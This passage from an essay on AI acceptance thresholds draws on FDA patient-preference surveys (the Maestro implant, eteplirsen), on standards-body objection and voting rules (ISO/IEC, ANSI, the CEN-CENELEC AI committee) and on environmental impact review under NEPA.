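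Averages are misleading here, as they are in a panel. Suppose half of the people in the implant survey have a c of 0.125, so they would accept eight more points of risk for the additional weight loss, while the other half have a c of 0.5 and would accept only two. The average is five, which makes implant B unacceptable because it adds six, even though half of the people would accept it.

### The obesity survey and the Maestro implant

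The first decision of this kind concerned obesity. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) reported a discrete choice experiment that the FDA sponsored. In an online survey, 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30, the usual definition of obesity, chose between weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features.

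RTI International, a research institute, conducted a survey with the FDA on the risks people would accept to lose weight. RTI's *Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision* reports that respondents would accept a 0.01% risk of death, or one in 10,000, to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years. The researchers also built a tool that reviewers could use to work out how much weight loss would justify a device's risks.

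In January 2015, the FDA approved the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant from EnteroMedics that sends electrical pulses to block signals in the vagus nerve between the stomach and the brain. In the main trial of 239 participants, surgeons implanted a working device in one group and a sham device, which delivered no current, in the other. This let the researchers separate the effect of the pulses from the effects of surgery, counselling and patients' expectations.

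The trial measured how much excess weight people lost, meaning weight above what they would have at a BMI of 25. The table shows the results from the FDA's safety and effectiveness summary, as reproduced in Innolitics' *Maestro Rechargeable System*.

| Requirement at 12 months | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of excess weight at least 10 percentage points greater than in the sham group | 8.5 points greater (24.4% against 15.9%) | No |
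| At least 55% of the device group lose 20% or more of their excess weight | 52.5% | No |
| At least 45% of the device group lose 25% or more of their excess weight | 38.3% | No |
| Serious complications from the device, its implantation or the therapy in fewer than 15% of the device group | 3.7% | Yes |

The device missed the first requirement by more than the table suggests. The rule required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference to be above 10 points, but the interval ran from 3.1 to 13.9. With an interval that wide, the observed difference would have had to be more than 15 points to pass. The device missed the other two requirements more narrowly. About five more of the 162 people in the device group would have had to reach the 20% mark, and 11 more the 25% mark.

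An earlier trial had found no effect, with excess weight loss of 12.1% in the device group and 12.0% in the sham group. EnteroMedics suggested that patients had not kept to the charging schedule, because that version of the device required them to wear equipment for several hours a day.

According to EnteroMedics (2014), an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 1 on 17 June 2014 that the device was safe, and 5 to 4 that the company had not shown it to be effective. The panel then voted 6 to 2, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. So at least two members must have thought the device was worth approving even though its effectiveness was unproven. The Hospitalist reports that those in favour thought the trial showed the device helped some patients lose weight.

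The panel also found the results at 18 months encouraging, as the difference between the groups had grown to 13.5 points. This evidence is weaker than it looks because only 72% of the device group and 55% of the sham group were still providing data, and many patients learned after the first year which device they had. People who discover that their implant does nothing may well stop trying to lose weight.

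RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* acknowledges that nobody can say how much weight the FDA gave the survey in approving the device. eNews Park Forest reports that the FDA considered the trial and the panel's advice, and "additionally" looked at the survey, which showed that a group of patients would accept the risks of such a device for the weight loss it was likely to provide. The panel had already voted that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the FDA usually follows its panels, so it might well have approved the device without the survey.

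The survey also fits Maestro less neatly than the announcement implied. Patients in the trial had an average BMI of 40.9, so about 39% of their body weight was excess. The device group lost 24.4% of that excess, or about 9.5% of body weight, which is close to the 10% in RTI's example. But the sham group lost about 6.2% of body weight, so the device itself accounted for only about 3.3%. RTI's example also assumed the loss would last five years, but the trial had followed patients for 18 months.

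The risk of death was even less certain. Nobody died in the trial, but only 157 people received a working implant, so the risk could have been as high as about 1.9%, nearly 200 times the 0.01% in RTI's example. Showing that the risk was no higher than 0.01% would take about 30,000 patients without a death.

The survey's respondents differed from the device's eventual patients too. People with a BMI as low as 30 could take part, but the FDA approved Maestro for people with a BMI of 40 to 45, or of 35 to 39.9 with a related illness such as high blood pressure. Severely obese people may accept more risk, so the survey may have understated the risk Maestro's patients would take. EnteroMedics had asked for approval with no upper limit on BMI, according to FDA (2014). By setting one, the FDA restricted the device to people like those in the trial. An AI regulator could similarly allow a model only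 for the groups on which the developer had tested it.

There is good reason to approve a device that the average patient would refuse, since some patients may want it and the rest can decline it. JD Supra's *Power to the Patients* quotes an FDA blog post explaining that the agency may approve a product for a well-informed subset of patients who value its benefits more than its risks, and may require the label to describe those patients. The Maestro device was no longer on sale by 2019.

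The order of events was less satisfactory. EnteroMedics and the FDA had agreed to the 10-point margin because they thought it represented a meaningful difference to patients, and the FDA looked at the survey after the device had missed that margin. A developer that can commission a survey after its model fails will be tempted to look for one that excuses the failure. A preference study is more convincing if it is used to set the threshold before the test. The FDA now encourages this, and a company that makes ear tubes for children used a preference study to help design its trial. In March 2026, the FDA issued separate guidance on weight-loss devices, which covers trial design and the weighing of benefits and risks (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finalizes guidance on weight-loss devices*).

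### Eteplirsen and pressure for a looser standard

Patients sometimes try to influence the standard of proof. Eteplirsen is a drug for some people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that mostly affects boys. People with Duchenne lack a working form of dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most need a wheelchair by their early teens and die young. The FDA reviews drugs and devices in separate centres, and *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments* describes the drug centre's approach to patient preferences as more qualitative. The drug centre had encouraged a patient group to propose draft guidance on involving Duchenne patients and their caregivers in its decisions.

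The drug's maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, relied mainly on a study of 12 boys and compared their ability to walk with that of earlier, untreated patients. More than 50 people spoke at a public hearing in April 2016, and most urged approval. Parents said their sons could still do things they would have expected the disease to take away. But the advisory panel voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the study did not show the drug to be effective.

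The FDA's reviewers also opposed approval, but Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug centre, overruled them. Ellis Unger, one of the senior reviewers, took the disagreement to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved eteplirsen that September under accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a laboratory measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure was dystrophin, which had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level in a group of treated boys. According to the label, nobody had established a clinical benefit.

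Later trials have not supported the decision. The FDA required Sarepta to run another trial, which missed its original deadline. The trial compares higher doses with the approved one and has no placebo group, so it could show that a larger dose works better but not directly that the approved dose works. In November 2025, Sarepta reported that a placebo-controlled trial of two closely related drugs had missed its main goal, an improvement in how fast boys climb stairs. The FDA had approved both on similar evidence about dystrophin. The result weakens the assumption that a small rise in dystrophin will help, though it does not prove that eteplirsen fails, since eteplirsen is a different drug for different mutations.

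The families and the reviewers disagreed about whether the drug worked at least as much as they seemed to disagree about how much risk dying children should take. The formula for maximum acceptable risk can separate the two questions. If a benefit has a probability q of being real, and people value a benefit in proportion to its probability, their maximum acceptable risk is q times what it would be for a certain benefit. In the implant example, if two people had the same values but one was 80% sure of the additional weight loss and the other was 10% sure, the first would accept 3.2 more points of risk and the second only 0.4.

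A preference study can measure how much the families would risk for a drug that works, or for one with a 10% chance of working, but it can't establish which of those eteplirsen is. Likewise, patients who ask for early access to a diagnostic model are entitled to accept more uncertainty than the developer would, but they need an honest estimate of it. It also matters whether anyone will resolve the uncertainty later, because a company that already has approval has less reason to do so quickly.

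### Who can challenge an FDA decision

The FDA has several procedures for challenging its decisions. Patients can use some of them, but the one designed for scientific disputes over devices is for companies.

| Procedure | Who can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing of an advisory panel | Anyone | Put evidence and views to the panel before it advises the FDA |
| Supervisory review | Any "interested person", including the manufacturer | Have a more senior official reconsider a decision |
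| Petition to review the approval of a high-risk device | Any interested person | Obtain a hearing or a review by independent experts |
| Petition to review the refusal of a high-risk device | The applicant | The same |
| Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel | A sponsor, applicant or manufacturer | Have outside experts examine a scientific dispute and advise the FDA |

An advisory panel is a group of outside experts whose advice the FDA does not have to follow. FDA's *Gastroenterology and Urology Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2014), the official notice of the Maestro meeting, describes the panel's function as providing advice and recommendations. Patients can speak in the public session, and device panels can include a non-voting patient representative. The eteplirsen hearing shows that a well-organised group can still have influence, though the group there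 persuaded the head of the centre more than it persuaded the panel.

Patients are formally entitled to seek supervisory review, but the process is awkward for them in practice. The senior official works from the FDA's file on the decision, much of which is confidential to the manufacturer. Manufacturers know what is in the file because they supplied most of it. If a patient brings new evidence, the matter usually goes back to the original reviewers.

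The petition rules favor people who want a stricter threshold over those who want a looser one. A patient who thinks an approved device is too dangerous can petition for a review, but a patient who wants a device the FDA has refused cannot, unless the manufacturer takes up the case. Anyone can send the FDA a general petition asking it to act, but this does not entitle them to a hearing before independent experts.

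Companies have seldom used the dispute resolution panel. Its first case, in 2001, concerned Intergel, a solution meant to stop tissues from sticking together after gynaecological surgery. An ordinary advisory panel had recommended against approval, but the dispute panel sided with the manufacturer, and the FDA approved the product. Its seller withdrew it in 2003 after reports of pain and repeat operations. One case is not enough to judge the procedure, but it illustrates the danger of letting only the party that wants approval appeal. An AI scheme that copied this procedure would let a developer contest a failed test but give the affected community no way to contest a pass.

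### Where the precedent fails for AI

Maestro's patients would have received both the weight loss and the complications, but many AI models benefit one group and put another at risk. When Amsterdam used a model to screen welfare applications, the expected savings went mostly to the city, while an honest applicant could gain little and might face a needless investigation. The maximum acceptable risk is the benefit divided by the utility lost per unit of risk, so if the honest applicant's benefit is zero, the acceptable risk is also zero and any error rate above zero would fail.

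A developer could respond by adding a benefit, such as a faster decision for applicants who agree to screening. This would make the survey answerable, but it could also pressure people who need the money quickly. And if the deployer could speed up decisions without the model, the speed is not a benefit of the model.

The right to refuse matters just as much. The FDA can approve an implant that half of patients would reject, because those patients can decline it. But a police force cannot search only the custody photographs of people who are comfortable with face recognition. A city could let applicants opt out of fraud screening, as Amsterdam did in its pilot, but if opting out were easy and had no consequences, dishonest applicants would have the most reason to do it. When people cannot refuse, it is not enough for a willing subset to accept the risk. Someone has to decide whether the objections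 of the rest should prevail, and the survey results cannot settle that.

Researchers could instead ask people to choose, as citizens, between policies that include "no model". But most respondents might face almost none of the risk. With the police software, for example, wrong matches were far more common in searches for Asian and Black people than in those for White people. Suppose 90% of respondents belong to groups with very low error rates and 70% of them accept the software, while only 20% of the remaining respondents do. Overall, 65% would accept it, even though 80% of the people who bear most of the errors would not. Researchers need to report the results for those groups separately, and the groups may need their own acceptance threshold.

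Respondents also need to know how an error would affect them. A surgical trial counts infections and repeat operations, which people can imagine. AI tests usually count false positives, and "a 2% chance of a false positive" could mean an email asking for a missing document or an unannounced visit to the applicant's home. A developer would have to find out how often each happens before a discrete choice experiment could produce a meaningful threshold.

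The precedent applies best to models that resemble ordinary medical devices. Someone who buys an app to check a mole gets the benefit, bears most of the risk and can choose not to use it. The precedent applies less well when a hospital has software read every scan, because the patient may benefit but may not know the software exists, let alone be able to refuse it.

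## Answering objections one by one: lessons from standards bodies

Many standards bodies, which write technical rules for things like electrical wiring and medical software, must reply to each written objection before they adopt a rule. Under such a procedure, someone who thought a model's acceptance threshold was too loose would get a reasoned reply, though not necessarily a stricter threshold. A preference survey can show that 30% of people would reject the model, but nobody then has to respond to their reasons.

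### What consensus requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish many of the world's computing standards, including some for AI. They define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The people drafting a standard must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

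A company that complains at one meeting and then drops the matter has not sustained its opposition. An "important part of the concerned interests" is harder to define. Under ISO guidance that predates the current rules, the committee's leaders decide case by case who qualifies. If they think an objection does not come from an important part, they record it and carry on. If they think it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, so no objector has a veto.

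This can leave a small group in a weak position even when it bears most of the harm. For example, the leaders of a committee on image generators could decide that people with dwarfism are too few to be an important part of the concerned interests.

Under ISO/IEC (2026), the first single rulebook for both organisations, a committee can start work on a new standard only if two-thirds of the participating national standards bodies that vote in a formal ballot are in favour. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against the proposal that lack a written justification. The secretariat may not judge whether a justification is valid.

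Suppose 18 countries vote for a new AI testing standard, ten vote against and two abstain. Support is 18 out of 28, or 64%, so the proposal fails. If two of the ten opponents gave no reasons, support would be 18 out of 26, or 69%, and the proposal would pass as long as enough of its supporters nominated experts to work on it.

Affected people have no vote of their own in this system. They can try to persuade their national body, or an organisation that represents them can take part as a liaison. Liaison organisations can include user groups but must be multinational, which excludes a tenants' union or a city's welfare recipients. National bodies comment on technical content mainly at the committee stage, which the chair can skip if the experts already agree. The chair is not supposed to skip it where that could compromise consensus, but a group with no expert taking part may find it hard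 to show that skipping it would do so.

### Following one objection through ANSI's procedure

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards in the United States and sets the procedure they must follow. Suppose one of them drafts a standard for live face recognition that allows one false alert per 1,000 faces, averaged over everyone the cameras scan. A residents' group objects that the limit should apply to each ethnic group separately. If a minority made up 10% of the people scanned and all the false alerts were for its members, their rate would be ten per 1,000, yet the system would still meet the limit.

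According to ANSI (2025), the residents can take part if they have a "direct and material interest" in the standard. The organisation may not impose undue financial barriers, require members of the voting committee to belong to any organisation, or unreasonably restrict membership to people with technical qualifications. It must announce the project at the start, which opens a 30-day comment period. If the residents ask in writing during that period for more information or a discussion, the organisation must reply in writing within 30 days of the comment deadline. Later, it publishes the draft for public comment, and the residents submit their objection.

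The organisation must then try to resolve the objection. It might adopt a limit on false alerts for each ethnic group, but that would be a substantive change, so it would have to invite public comment. It might instead offer to make police forces report false alerts by ethnic group, without setting a limit for each. If the residents accept this, the objection is resolved.

If an objection remains unresolved, the organisation must tell the objector in writing what it has decided and why. It must also tell them that they can appeal. The voting committee then receives the objection and an account of the attempt to resolve it, and every member can respond, confirm their vote or change it. The organisation also reports the objection to ANSI's Board of Standards Review, unless ANSI has authorised it to approve its own standards.

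The residents might have a more basic objection, that police should not scan passers-by at all. Under ANSI's rules, an organisation may not dismiss a committee member's vote against a draft just because the comments with it are "procedural or philosophical" and offer no alternative wording, as long as they relate to the proposal. It also may not tell opponents that it will treat their silence as withdrawing their votes. These protections would have helped Amsterdam's Participation Council, which had no amendment to offer that would have made profiling acceptable.

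### The arithmetic of the vote

ANSI lets each organisation propose its own voting rule, but gives an example in which a majority of the committee must return a ballot, including abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting for or against must be in favour. As in the ISO/IEC rule, votes against without relevant comments normally don't count. The table applies the example rule to a committee of 24, two of whom return no ballot.

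| Ballot | In favour | Against, with reasons | Against, no reasons | Abstain | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 14 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 14/20 = 70% | Passes |
| One member changes sides after reading the objection | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 13/20 = 65% | Fails |
| The same, but one opponent gives no reasons | 13 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 13/19 = 68% | Passes |

In this example, the residents need to persuade only one member, so showing the objection to the voters can change the result of a close vote. When support is overwhelming, the standard passes with the objection unresolved.

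The rule can also produce odd results when few members take a position. If 13 of the 24 members returned ballots and ten of them abstained, two votes to one would be enough to adopt the standard.

The result also depends on who sits on the committee. ANSI's usual test of balance is that no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety-related standards, or a majority on a committee for other standards. On a committee of 24, developers could hold up to eight seats if the standard is safety-related and up to 12 if it is not.

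On a 24-member committee that needs a two-thirds vote to adopt a draft, a category with eight seats could not block one alone if everyone voted, because the other 16 members would make up exactly two-thirds. This protects the community from a veto by developers, but it also lets eight developers and eight deployers adopt a pass-fail threshold that all eight remaining members oppose.

Those eight remaining members might not include anyone the model affects. ANSI tells organisations to consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. For face recognition, the users are police forces, and the general-interest seats could all go to academics. ANSI lists the "directly affected public" only as an optional further category. A committee on AI models that harm people who never use them should include this category from the start, because it could otherwise meet the balance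 test without any of those people.

### What an appeal can decide

Anyone with a direct and material interest can appeal if a procedural failure has harmed them, though they have to prove the harm. They normally appeal to the standards organisation first and then to ANSI. Any fee must be reasonable, and people must be able to ask for a waiver. The organisation has to hear procedural appeals, including complaints that a technical issue did not get due process, but it can choose whether to hear appeals about technical content. The residents could therefore appeal if nobody had answered their objection, but they would have no guaranteed right to appeal because they thought the answer was wrong.

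A dispute over a training standard for forensic document examiners, who compare handwriting and look for forgeries, illustrates the difference. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the standard, known as Standard 155, and an alternate member of the committee that wrote it appealed to ANSI's Board of Standards Review. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (2026) quotes his complaint at length in its reply of 23 June.

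He divided examiners into two groups. About 125 belonged to or supported a certification scheme that requires at least two years of full-time training in a recognised laboratory. At least 50 others had trained in the private sector, nearly always part-time over four years. He argued that the first group dominated the committee and had written a standard that favoured its own kind of training.

The Academy replied that ANSI measures balance by people's interest in a standard, such as whether they produce or use something, not by their training. The largest of its approved interest categories held seven of the 25 seats, or 28%. Two appeal panels, one of which heard a case about an earlier standard, had already rejected the claim of domination. The Academy added that it had never asked applicants how they trained, so it could not have chosen them on that basis.

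This last argument is good evidence against deliberate stacking, but it does not show that the committee was balanced on the question in dispute, since a committee can be lopsided on a subject nobody asked about. The Academy's categories also include two for users, one for government and one for everyone else. If each category had up to a third of the seats, practitioners could hold nearly two-thirds of them without breaking the rule. The Academy's account of its recruitment suggests it did not aim for this, since most of the seats it filled between 2018 and 2025 went to academics, producers and people from the legal system.

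The appellant may also have been wrong about what the standard requires. He said it recognised only examiners who had trained full-time for 24 months. According to the Academy, the standard gives 4,000 hours as an estimate of the training needed, sets no maximum length for a programme, and allows some instruction without workplace supervision. The guidance it replaced had a limit of four years. But the Academy also said that "technical content, as such, is not subject to the appeals process", so the appeal could not settle whether 4,000 hours is the right amount. An affected community that thinks a model's acceptance threshold is ten times too high would face the same difficulty.

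People accused of forgery have an interest in how well examiners are trained, but both sides in this appeal were examiners. In 2018, the Academy had 25 applicants for three vacancies on the committee, yet it left one seat empty because nobody had applied in the consumer category. An open invitation is evidently not enough to bring in people who don't follow the field's newsletters.

Procedural appeals can also fail to correct manipulation that breaks no rule. The appellant cited *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, a 1988 US Supreme Court case. Makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join the association responsible for a widely used electrical code and vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic conduit. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had circumvented its rules without violating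 them, but the Supreme Court held that they could still be liable under antitrust law. The Academy denied that anything similar had happened on its committee. As the Academy describes it, the appellant's case rests more on people's backgrounds than on evidence of coordinated voting.

### Why EU standards carry legal weight

An American National Standard is usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Some European standards have a more direct legal effect. The European Commission explained the system in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

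EU product laws set essential requirements and leave much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks recognised standards organisations to write. When a standard is ready, the Commission checks it and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it does, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For high-risk AI, these include the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy".

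This makes a loose standard harder to challenge than a loose company policy. Suppose a harmonised standard let developers average error rates over everyone, as in the face recognition example. A developer that did so could rely on the presumption, even if most of the errors fell on one group. People in that group would have to argue against both the developer and the standard.

After publication, only a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Before publication, anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, which the standards organisations run through their national members. The enquiry is therefore the best opportunity for most affected people to object, but it may come years before they encounter a model that relies on the standard.

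The Commission can reject a standard that experts have agreed on. Its officials concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well while still exposing other people to a risk of harm.

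The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. An instruction to "choose a suitable threshold" might fail this check. But a standard could probably pass without giving a number if it specified how a developer must select, justify and test a threshold. Such a standard would settle many disputes about measurement but leave the developer to settle disputes about how much failure is acceptable.

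### Who sits on JTC 21

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021 to write AI standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials are observers and advisers, but they don't vote or draft the standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained that large technology companies were overrepresented on the committee. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that companies should have a central role because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

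The questionnaire does not settle the matter, because an "independent" expert could be a consultant with technology companies as clients. The campaigners had asked for consultants to disclose whom they represent, but the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Even an accurate headcount would not show who does most of the drafting, since a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while an academic may have to fit the work around teaching.

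EU law recognises four organisations as representatives of interests that might otherwise go unheard. The amounts below are average annual EU grants for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part.

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
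| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups | €366,000 |

These roles let consumer and union experts argue about a threshold while the committee is writing it, an opportunity most affected communities don't get. But the national standards bodies, which are the members of CEN and CENELEC, hold the formal vote on a finished standard. ANEC can tell the committee that a false positive rate is too high for consumers, and the national bodies can still adopt a standard that allows it. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations also struggle with the cost and length of the process and with how standards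 bodies are run.

Other groups also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children; Equinet, a network of equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. They cover many of the people high-risk AI affects, but no group on the list specifically represents welfare applicants, criminal suspects or migrants, who are among those with the most at stake.

### What outsiders can see

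CEN and CENELEC say working documents should not go outside the bodies cooperating in their work. Their code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who said what in a meeting, unless it is in the official minutes or the speaker agrees. A consumer expert who wants to ask patients about a draft threshold therefore can't simply post it online.

There are some good reasons for confidentiality. Engineers may speak more freely if their employers' competitors can't quote them, and CEN and CENELEC earn money by selling standards. The two bodies have also done more to inform the public about AI than about most subjects. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the committee's task group reviews, covers European and international work. It is free and had about 500 subscribers when the Commission wrote its reply.

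The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets this as applying only after it has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal. Until then, it says, it must refuse access to preparatory documents if disclosure would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. On this reading, objectors gain a right to see a standard only once it is much harder to change. The public enquiry partly makes up for this by showing them a draft, but it does not reveal the arguments that the committee considered and rejected.

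ANSI's rules show that a standards organisation can disclose more about its members. Any interested party can ask for the name, affiliation and interest category of everyone on a voting committee. If a member serves as an individual, the organisation must name anyone who funds their participation. The campaigners wanted European rules modelled on those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that the ban on conflicts of interest in those groups would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a reasonable argument against copying the ban, but not against disclosure, since companies can disclose their interests and still take part.

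### Speeding up the drafts

JTC 21 fell behind schedule, and the Commission urged CEN and CENELEC to act. In October 2025, the two organizations announced exceptional measures. Small groups of experts who were already active would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could go to publication without a separate formal vote.

Drafting in small groups and dropping the formal vote both make it harder to object. A consumer organisation with one expert for several standards is less likely to have a place in a small drafting group than a company with a large team. The committee revises a draft in response to comments from the enquiry, and national bodies usually then vote on the revised text. Without that vote, a national body that supported the draft in the enquiry has no equivalent chance to change its mind if the committee handles an objection badly.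 ANSI's procedure protects that chance by sending unresolved objections and substantive changes back to the voters.

Delay hurts affected people too. If the AI Act's requirements applied before any standards were ready, developers would have to interpret "appropriate" accuracy for themselves, and communities would have to argue with each developer separately. This was a stronger reason to hurry in October 2025 than it is now, because the EU has since postponed the high-risk requirements. CEN and CENELEC could use some of the extra time to restore the formal vote for any standard that changes substantially after the enquiry.

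### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry that September. By the following spring, she was satisfied that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the committee. But in her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she raised the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and the participant list. She noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest in finished standards extends to documents about how experts wrote them. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

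The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She also suggested ways to encourage the organisations to be more transparent.

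The decision favours the Commission, but it does not show that JTC 21 is balanced or that its drafts protect people well enough. The Ombudsman examines the conduct of EU institutions, not of private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. She made non-binding suggestions that the Commission encourage changes only the standards organisations can make. The campaigners therefore got official support for more transparency but no right to see the minutes. As in the forensic appeal, the review covered how an institution had handled the process, not whether a particular error rate was acceptable.

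### Adapting the procedure to a dispute over one model

Standards committees write general rules for many products, while a community may be objecting to one model that is about to go into use. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though they can extend the deadline once by up to a year. A developer could replace its model several times while a committee was still discussing how to test the first version.

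The steps for handling a single objection could move much faster. A developer could publish a draft criterion before testing, accept objections for 30 days, and send each objector a decision with reasons, using the same text for identical objections. A panel with seats for affected people would then see the unresolved objections and vote on the criterion. None of this requires an international committee. The panel could also approve a criterion for later versions of the model at the same time.

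A written reply is most useful when the objector has noticed a mistake or an omission. If residents point out that an average hides differences between ethnic groups, the developer can add a limit for each group or explain why the test is too small to support one. When the two sides disagree about how many false alerts are tolerable, a reply can explain the developer's reasons but is unlikely to persuade the people who will bear the errors. The vote then settles the dispute, so the allocation of seats matters more than the quality of the replies.

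In September 2026, leading AI laboratories were discussing setting up their own standards body. Such a body could write criteria quickly, because its members run the tests and know how their models fail. But it would consist mainly of the organisations whose models have to pass, so it would need a limit on developers' seats like ANSI's and a separate membership category for people who neither build nor use the models.

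Even then, few people might see an objection. The committee, the objector and usually ANSI's review board see it under ANSI's procedure. A person whom the model wrongly flags two years later may never learn that someone predicted the problem, or how the committee replied.

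## Publishing the disagreement before the decision: lessons from environmental review

Standards bodies mostly show an objection only to the people who will vote on it. By contrast, US environmental law required federal agencies to handle objections in public for more than 40 years. Before approving a dam, a railway or a ski resort, an agency had to publish a draft account of the likely damage, invite comments from anyone, and publish its replies. A developer could treat a model's pass-fail criterion the same way. The US government withdrew the rules behind much of this procedure in 2025, so the older version is more useful to copy.

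The procedure comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. The act requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it builds, funds or approves a major project that would significantly affect the environment. Less harmful projects get a shorter environmental assessment, or no review if they belong to a category the agency considers normally harmless.

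### The steps of a review

In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued binding rules for how all agencies must apply the law. Apart from technical changes and one amendment, the rules stayed the same for 40 years, according to *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026). Also in 1978, a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The US Forest Service had to review the plan, and the Supreme Court later described the review in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

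A review begins with scoping, when the agency announces the project and decides which effects to study. The Forest Service looked at water, soil, wildlife, air, traffic and the local economy, as well as the houses and hotels that the resort would attract to the valley below. Scoping works much like a harm definition, since the agency may never quantify an effect it leaves out.

The agency then chooses alternatives to compare. The Forest Service studied five, from no action to a resort with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. The no-action alternative shows how much of the damage would happen anyway. The Forest Service expected that even without a resort, more cars and wood stoves in the valley would push air quality below state standards unless someone took preventive measures, so the fair measure of the resort's harm was the pollution it would add. Amsterdam similarly measured caseworkers'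 bias before introducing its welfare model.

The Forest Service then circulated a draft statement in 1982. The 1978 rules gave the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft. The agency then had to respond by changing its alternatives, improving its analysis, correcting its facts or explaining why a comment needed no further answer. These responses resemble the written replies standards bodies send to objectors, except that anyone could read the exchange.

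One rule went further by requiring the final statement to discuss "any responsible opposing view" that the draft had not covered adequately, and to give the agency's response. An agency therefore could not leave a serious rival estimate in an appendix and present its own as undisputed.

After the final statement, the agency issues a record of decision. Under the 1978 rules, the record stated what the agency had chosen and why, which alternatives it had considered, and which of them was best for the environment. Courts treat the record as the agency's final action, so people can sue over it (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

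### A dispute over deer

The main disagreement about Sandy Butte concerned mule deer, which spent the winter in the valley. The state's Department of Game estimated that the affected area held more than 30,000 deer and that the herd could shrink by more than half. The Forest Service put the possible loss at 15%. For a herd of 30,000, that would be a loss of more than 15,000 deer by the state's estimate and 4,500 by the Forest Service's.

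The state also measured the harm in money. Hunters had killed 3,247 deer in the area in 1981 and spent an average of $1,980 per deer killed, or about $6.4 million in total. Losing half the herd would cost local businesses over $3 million a year. By the same reasoning, the Forest Service's figure of a 15% loss would cost them just under $1 million.

In its final statement, the Forest Service kept its own figure but summarised the state's view in the main text. It answered that the ski runs would do little direct harm to the deer, and that most of the loss would come from building on private land, which was hard to predict. It suggested zoning, tax incentives and conservation agreements to protect the deer's winter range, but most of these were up to state and local governments.

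The statement clearly showed that the two agencies disagreed about the evidence. It set no limit on acceptable deer losses, because NEPA did not require the Forest Service to set one. Residents had also objected to the draft through the Methow Valley Citizens Council, but the rival estimate came from a state agency. A group without its own wildlife experts would have found it harder to produce such an estimate.

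The Forest Service approved a resort for 8,200 skiers in 1984. The residents' council and other groups appealed within the agency, lost, and sued. An appeals court agreed that the agency needed a developed plan for reducing the damage, and a worst-case analysis if it could not properly estimate the effect on the deer. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd, because NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The resort never opened, so nobody could check either estimate.

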